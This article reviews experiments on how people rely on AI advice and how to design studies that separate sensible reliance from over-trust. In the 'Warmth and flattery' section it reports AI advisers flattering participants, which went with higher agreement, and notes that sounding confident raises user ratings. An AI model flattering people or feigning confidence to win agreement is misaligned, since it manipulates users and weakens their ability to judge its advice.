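Chatbots increasingly ask a question or two before making a recommendation. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects how carefully people check the answer. Each of 180 participants made three everyday decisions from a set of six that included buying earbuds, planning a night in New York and arranging dinner for friends. Each decision came with three firm requirements. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers.

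People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations unchanged. The rate rose from 61 to 76 percent for recommendations that met every requirement and from 39 to 52 percent for those that broke one. These people also spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average instead of 81. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they distinguished the two kinds of recommendation, was about 0.7, compared with 0.6 without the questions, so the questions mostly made people more willing to accept recommendations.

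The extra acceptance was concentrated on the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60 percent of faulty recommendations when the fault lay in one of those topics and 43 percent when it lay elsewhere. In one case, the assistant asked a participant whether she wanted to install a smart lock herself or have someone else do it. It then recommended a lock that suited her choice but took two weeks to arrive, although she needed it within one. Zheng and colleagues think that a topic can feel settled once the assistant has asked about it and used the answer. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the appeal of a recommendation that fits a person's tastes.

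Part of the rise in acceptance was a benefit. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19 to 11 percent of cases, presumably because the assistant had already taken those tastes into account. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm of accepting more faulty recommendations depends on how often recommendations are faulty. In the experiment, two thirds were. If only 10 in 100 were, the same rates would lead people to accept unchanged about 13 more sound recommendations and about one more faulty one. That would be worthwhile for most dinners, but not if the assistant asks whether the guests like spicy food and then suggests a satay for someone with a peanut allergy.

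### Counter-arguments and pauses

An AI can also give reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested giving these reasons only when people's trust was high. Members of the public answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, with 30 problems per person. On each problem, they gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

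Doctors' trust in the AI affected both kinds of error. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

When people's trust was above 8, one version of the AI added a counter-argument, for instance that bronchitis was the most likely diagnosis but certain symptoms could point to something else. People then followed wrong advice 10 to 23 percent less often, depending on the task, and their accuracy rose by 8 to 20 percent. The combined rate of following wrong advice and rejecting right advice also fell, so people were not just rejecting more advice indiscriminately.

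Showing a counter-argument every time worked less well. In the science task with an overconfident AI, it left people with high trust worse off than showing none. Similarly, arguments in favour of the AI's answer helped when people's trust was below 5, but doctors who saw them on every case became less accurate.

Simply slowing people down had mixed results. Making them wait 10 seconds before they could accept advice reduced errors when their trust was high. Showing a 10-second message that the AI was thinking made no difference when their trust was low. The first delay probably helped because people could already see the advice and had time to consider it.

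Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the test with a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which generated arguments for its answer when people's trust was low and against it when trust was high. In those cases, people who saw the arguments were 67.8 percent accurate, compared with 58.4 percent for people who did not.

These are some of the best results for any measure, but they come from groups of only 20 to 30 people and depend on two things that everyday chatbots lack. First, the AI knew how much each person trusted it because it asked after every problem. When the researchers instead estimated trust from people's behaviour, the correlation with the real ratings was about 0.5 at best. Second, participants learned the right answer every time, which kept their trust tied to the AI's performance. Without feedback, a person's trust could be high or low for no good reason, and nobody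 has shown that the same rule would still help.

### Warmth and flattery

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people saw the answers in a neutral tone, while others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

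Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, but it also nearly doubled the odds that they agreed with a right one. The first effect is barely statistically significant and the second narrowly misses significance, so there is no good evidence that warmth makes wrong advice especially persuasive. Warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy or on whether people checked.

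Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 opened none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Opening more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. People who also consulted other AI tools did better, but they may have been more skilled at this kind of search.

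Evidence on flattery is only correlational. Jones and colleagues used an AI model to label the tactics in their study's conversations. When the AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high. That would raise a 70 percent agreement rate to about 85 percent. The analysis controlled for whether participants had opened with an objection, but flattery wasn't randomly assigned, and the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. The result also combines right and wrong advice, so we can't tell whether flattery makes people less selective or just more likely to agree. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40 percent of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in 8 percent.

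### Answering before seeing the advice

Having people answer before they see the advice may make them more reluctant to follow it without making them more selective. In the experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who answered first came closer to the right amount of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the advice. Bo and colleagues treat answering first as an intervention in its own right, and warn that showing advice alongside the question can produce artificially high rates of following wrong advice.

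In the experiments on reminders, feedback, confidence and counter-arguments, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the results may not apply to people who open a chatbot with no answer in mind. The measures might work better for those people, because they have more room to improve, or worse, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the advice. Requiring people to answer first would also probably drive some of them to another chatbot, for example when a traveller just wants a train time.

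### User ratings as a guide

Companies often judge changes to a chatbot by user ratings, which can favour the wrong changes. People found the advice less helpful with each of Bo and colleagues' three measures, including the reminder that may have made them more selective. In the puzzle experiment, participants rated the AI's usefulness at 2.48 out of 4 when it expressed high confidence and 1.87 when it expressed only slight confidence. Matching confidence to correctness made a much smaller difference (2.21 against 2.09), so a developer could raise ratings more by making the AI sound sure. People who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt less need to double-check it, although most of its recommendations were faulty.

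People's ratings of an adviser are more informative when they know how its advice turned out. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants who got feedback rated the always-right adviser's reliability at 4.1 out of 7 and the always-wrong one's at 2.5. In the second experiment, without feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. A company whose users rarely get feedback would therefore have to test its measures on questions whose answers it already knows.

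## What experiment can tell good reliance from over-trust?

To tell good reliance from over-trust, researchers can give people an AI that is less accurate than they are, tell some of them so, and see who still follows it. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, someone who over-trusts it and someone who relies on it sensibly may give the same answers. The experiment also needs a record of what people would have answered without the AI, because four of the five common measures of reliance depend on that record.

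### Five measures of reliance

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 two-option questions, see an AI's answer to each one, and then answer again. Both are right on 65 questions at first, and the AI is right on 75. The numbers here are invented:

| Initial answer | AI's answer | Questions | Anna switches on | Ben switches on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
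| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 10 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, which are other names for the adoption rate and the reliance level. Anna and Ben both have an agreement fraction of 80 percent and a switch fraction of 50 percent, but Anna ends up with 85 right answers and Ben with 65, no more than he started with.

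Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that tell them apart:

relative AI reliance = wrong initial answers changed to the AI's right answer / all cases where the initial answer was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right initial answers kept / all cases where the initial answer was right and the AI was wrong

Anna scores 80 percent on the first measure and 100 percent on the second, while Ben scores 40 and 33 percent. Both measures leave out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues think it matters morally whether someone made a mistake because of the AI's advice or would have made it anyway.

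We have to read relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. In it, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. In the group that saw no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent. This means the group followed wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as it followed right advice, which gives a *d′* of about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these people seldom changed their minds whether the advice was right or wrong.

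A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. They followed 38.9 percent of right advice and 30.6 percent of wrong advice. Because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly, Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. This is weak evidence, because the rate of following right advice rose about 7 points more than the rate of following wrong advice, and we estimate from the reported test results that this difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

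*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern but interprets it more cautiously. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent. The paper warns against concluding from this that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Its combined score for appropriate reliance still rose, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Such a score can rise just because people follow a mostly accurate AI more often.

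Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also don't measure whether following the AI was reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but they chose 16 reviews on which it was right half the time. Participants did not know either figure. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time on her own does well to always follow an AI that is right 86 percent of the time, but in this experiment she would have scored zero on relative self-reliance.

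When answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person's estimate moves divided by its initial distance from the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts in pathology, found an average weight of 0.51. The researchers excluded cases where the initial estimate already equalled the advice, because the calculation would divide by zero. An average near 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half of them adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it. The measure also ignores direction, so someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and moves to 30 gets the same 0.5 as someone who moves to 50.

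### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers do not agree on which of these cases should count. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Ten use what the reviewers call the traditional view, in which people should end up with the AI's answer when it is right and not when it is wrong, whatever they thought at first. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The remaining two use a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

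A person may start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the AI, and keep it. This is over-reliance in the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view, but Schemmer and colleagues don't count it as over-reliance. Anna follows 10 of the AI's 25 wrong suggestions, so a traditional study would report 40 percent over-reliance, although she never gave up a right answer.

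Figliè and colleagues list a much more lenient criterion, under which reliance is excessive if people give up right answers for wrong advice more often than wrong answers for right advice. Ben fails this test (67 percent versus 40 percent), but someone who follows every suggestion would pass it, however bad the AI is.

This disagreement may partly explain why measures to improve reliance have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis count 7 studies with positive effects, 5 with negative effects and 6 with no clear effect. If a study reports only how often people follow wrong advice, anything that makes them more reluctant to follow advice in general will look like a success.

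### What to vary

Asking people for an initial answer before they see the advice shows whether it changed their minds, but also affects how they respond to it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment that randomly assigned trainee teachers to form a judgement before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who judged first were less likely to follow misleading advice. The paper notes that committing to an answer could also make people resist good advice.

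Seeing advice first can push people away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing seeing advice before making an estimate with seeing it afterwards. People who saw the advice first tended to adjust away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this work, people who answered first were more accurate, but both orders were better than having no advice.

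An experiment can measure the effect of order by asking only a random half of participants for an answer before they see the advice. People who know that advice is coming may put little effort into their first answer. Paying them for either the first or the final answer, chosen at random, gives them a reason to take both seriously.

**A group without advice.** People also change their minds without advice, and a group that answers twice without seeing the AI shows how often. This group is useful even if everyone else answers once before seeing the advice on each case, because advice on earlier cases can influence those answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to judge whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. They noticed that repeated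 use of the AI could shift even the answers people gave before seeing its advice.

The experiment should place the AI's errors at random. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants chose which of two countries had more people, and the AI always recommended the country they hadn't chosen. Its advice was therefore right exactly when the participant was wrong, so it was less accurate for participants who were better at the task. The paper acknowledges that this design can't show whether people respond to an AI's accuracy.

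Researchers can separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a hard question by deciding at random, for each participant, which suggestions will be wrong. Every question then comes with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others. The error rate should also be realistic, because people arrive with expectations from everyday use, as Shaw and Nave's participants probably did. However, researchers can't use randomly placed errors to test whether participants would learn the patterns that a real chatbot's errors often follow.

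**Stated or hidden accuracy.** Telling a random half of participants how accurate the AI is helps to separate people who misjudge its accuracy from people who know the figure and don't act on it. Stating the figure may not be enough by itself. The students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment knew that their AI had been right 76 percent of the time, but they solved only 49.8 percent of the puzzles after seeing its answers, up from 37.0 percent alone. Some of the shortfall is because the AI was right less than 76 percent of the time when it disagreed with them, but they may also have doubted the figure.

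Researchers should therefore ask every participant to estimate how many of the AI's answers were right, and pay for close estimates. A general trust questionnaire is a poor substitute. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the system more had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance, meaning they accepted its advice more readily whether it was right or wrong.

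Feedback on the right answers changes what people believe about their own ability as well as about the AI. Gaole He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions and advice from an AI that was right on four of every six. Some participants also worked through a four-question tutorial that explained their mistakes. People who overestimated their own scores had been relying on the AI too little, and they relied on it more appropriately after the tutorial. People who had underestimated themselves did worse after it, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. An experiment that gives feedback should give it to a randomly chosen group and ask participants how well they think they are doing.

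An experiment could vary the stakes by paying 5 pence for a right answer on some questions and 50 pence on others, chosen at random. Any difference in behaviour would then come from the money. Comparing travel questions with medical ones instead would change the topic and the difficulty along with the stakes.

In everyday life, people usually get AI advice because they asked for it. People who ask are probably less sure of their own answer, so a high rate of reliance among them may be weak evidence about the AI. An experiment can compare them with a randomly chosen group that gets the advice without asking. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which, in some rounds, participants have to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see a second AI's recommendation. This lets the researchers distinguish people who didn't want the advice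 from people who tried and failed to get it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compares advice that appears alongside the question with advice that comes later and only on request.

An experiment can let participants pay to check the AI's advice. Suppose a right answer earns 20 pence, and seeing the correct answer before deciding costs 4 pence. By the earlier checking rule, on a question where participants could only guess, the check is worth 2 pence if the AI is right 90 percent of the time and 8 pence if it is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who cares only about the money will decline to pay if she thinks the AI is right more than 80 percent of the time. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is therefore sensible if it is right 90 percent of the time, but suggests over-trust if it is right only 60 percent of the time.

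### A design with four groups

An experiment could combine several of these choices by dividing people into four groups. Everyone answers 20 two-option questions that people alone get right 80 percent of the time, sees the AI's answer to each, and answers again without feedback. The AI is right 90 percent of the time for two of the groups and 60 percent for the other two. In each pair, one group is told the AI's accuracy and the other isn't. All four groups are told that people like them usually get 80 percent right.

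Since the errors are random, the earlier formula gives the AI's accuracy when it disagrees with a participant:

90-percent AI: (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69 percent

60-percent AI: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27 percent

Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong should therefore follow the first AI in every disagreement and the second in none.

Now consider four kinds of user, and assume that people who don't learn the AI's accuracy expect it to be 90 percent, as they might from using chatbots at home. The first follows whichever source she thinks is more accurate, herself or the AI. The second matches probabilities, so she follows the AI as often as she thinks it is right. The third over-trusts the AI. She thinks it is right at least 90 percent of the time, even after reading that the figure is 60. The fourth discriminates, following 90 percent of right advice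 and 20 percent of wrong advice in every group. (In reality she would probably also become more reluctant on learning that the AI was poor.)

The table shows the share of right advice and then the share of wrong advice that each would follow when the AI disagrees with her:

| User | AI right 90%, told or hidden | AI right 60%, told | AI right 60%, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the more accurate source | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
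| Matches probabilities | 90% / 90% | 60% / 60% | 90% / 90% |
| Over-trusts | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Discriminates | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% |

These rates lead to the following shares of right final answers:

| User | AI right 90%, told or hidden | AI right 60%, told | AI right 60%, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the more accurate source | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Matches probabilities | 89% | 68% | 62% |
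| Over-trusts | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Discriminates | 95% | 84% | 84% |

With the 90-percent AI, the over-truster and the person who follows the more accurate source give the same answer to every question, so a larger sample can't tell them apart. The over-truster may believe the AI is right 99 percent of the time, but she acts just as she would if she knew the true figure. The adoption rate is even less informative here, since all four users end up with the AI's answer on 92 to 100 percent of questions.

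These types of people differ clearly in the group that knows its AI is 60 percent accurate. When the AI disagrees with them, people who follow the more accurate source never take its answer, matchers take it 60 percent of the time, and over-trusters always take it. Discriminators rely on it 39 percent of the time, but a better way to recognise them is that they take right advice more often than wrong advice, a gap that shows up in every group.

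An experiment that gives everyone a bad AI and hides the 60-percent figure can't distinguish the over-truster from the person who follows the more accurate source. Both over-trust the AI, but the second person only came with a reasonable expectation and would drop it on hearing the true figure.

The design also requires questions that people can answer fairly well alone. If they could only guess, even the 60-percent AI would be more accurate than they are. Following it every time would then be sensible, and the experiment again could not identify who over-trusts the AI.

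Following an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, even after learning its accuracy, still isn't proof of over-trust. A participant may doubt that her own accuracy matches the 80 percent she read about, or she may be clicking through to finish sooner. Her estimates help distinguish these reasons from over-trust. If she follows every suggestion and says that 18 of the AI's 20 answers were right, she over-trusts it. If she says 12, she knows how accurate it is and has some other reason for following it. Asking how many questions she would have got right alone may show whether that reason is low confidence in herself.

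### How many people it takes

Suppose a researcher wants to tell whether 90 percent of one group follow the AI and 80 percent of another, from one decision per person. By the usual conventions, which allow a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196 people

Four groups of 200 would require 800 participants, while the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309. Measuring the reliance level also requires 200 decisions per group on which the person and the AI disagree. When the AI is 90 percent accurate, they disagree on only 26 percent of decisions, so that group would need about 750 people if each person answered one question.

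Asking each person 20 questions helps, but one person's decisions resemble each other, so an extra question adds less information than a question put to a new person. If each person has *m* disagreements and the correlation between her decisions is *ρ*, her *m* decisions provide about as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With the 60-percent AI, a participant has about 9 disagreements. If *ρ* is 0.3, these are equivalent to about 2.6 independent decisions, so about 75 people would provide as much information as 200 people with one disagreement each.

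A realistic error rate also makes it rare for a participant to be right when the AI is wrong. With the 90-percent AI, this will happen on an average of only 1.6 of each participant's 20 questions. That is far too few to calculate relative self-reliance for each participant, although 200 participants together would supply about 320 such cases.

Another reason to have each person make several decisions is that different behaviors can produce the same group average. Suppose a group knows its AI is right 60 percent of the time and follows it in 60 percent of disagreements. Everyone might be matching probabilities, or six in ten people might always follow the AI while the rest never do. With nine disagreements each, the matchers would cluster around five or six switches to the AI's answer, while people in the mixed group would switch either every time or never.

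Researchers should also calculate in advance how much anyone could gain from using the AI well, as Guo and colleagues recommend in their method for separating reliance loss from discrimination loss. In this design, even the discriminator, who is much more selective than people in most experiments, gets only 4 or 5 more answers right in 100 than the better source alone. A study that measured only final accuracy could easily miss her skill.

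### What a laboratory cannot show

Participants in experiments like this answer someone else's questions, for small sums, in one sitting. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used participants who were novices at the task and 7 used a simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers choose where the errors occur, but people may treat a real assistant differently after using it for months. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely tracked how reliance changes over time.

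Experimenters also have to decide in advance what counts as one piece of advice, but real conversations seldom divide into separate pieces. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot can shape how a person sees a problem before it recommends anything, and that the person may accept one part of an answer and reject another. For example, someone who asks for a plan for Saturday might keep the museum and drop the restaurant. The researchers suggest tracking which parts of an answer people use, how their choices develop over a conversation, and whether they open sources to check the answer.

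Some of this is possible in a laboratory. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, researchers coded transcripts of students' ChatGPT conversations and recorded separately whether a student's final answer matched ChatGPT's final recommendation, whether the student had changed answers to match it, and whether the accepted recommendation was wrong.

For decisions without a right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by results, if necessary days or weeks later. They would count a case as over-reliance if a person relied on the AI and didn't reach her goal. This test has the same weakness in single cases as counting wrong answers, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Results are more useful when researchers compare averages between randomly assigned groups.

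A field trial could test this with a travel assistant whose users agree to take part. On one request in ten, chosen at random, the app would ask which train the user was leaning towards before showing its recommendation. On some other requests, it would list the trains without recommending one, to provide a comparison. The log would record which ticket the user bought and whether they opened the timetable first, so users wouldn't have to remember weeks later whether they had followed the advice. When two trains looked equally good, the app could recommend one of them at random to measure deference, as the pension experiment did with its two portfolios.

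Another advantage of trains is that researchers can look up how both ran, so they would know whether the advice was right even when the traveller never finds out.

A real assistant makes enough errors for an experiment to use, and it would be wrong to plant more in advice that people are going to act on. Suppose the assistant is right in 80 percent of disagreements about weekday journeys but only 30 percent of those about Sundays with engineering works. The app could show these figures to a random half of users. If those users followed it less on Sundays than the others did, the others had probably been overestimating it. If the figures made no difference, users might have known them already or might not have believed them. Asking users how often they think the assistant is right on Sundays would help to tell which.

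Such a trial would need many users or a long time. Someone who makes 200 requests a year would be asked about her initial preference 20 times. If she and the assistant disagreed about a quarter of the time, she would contribute five disagreements a year, and perhaps one of them would involve a Sunday.
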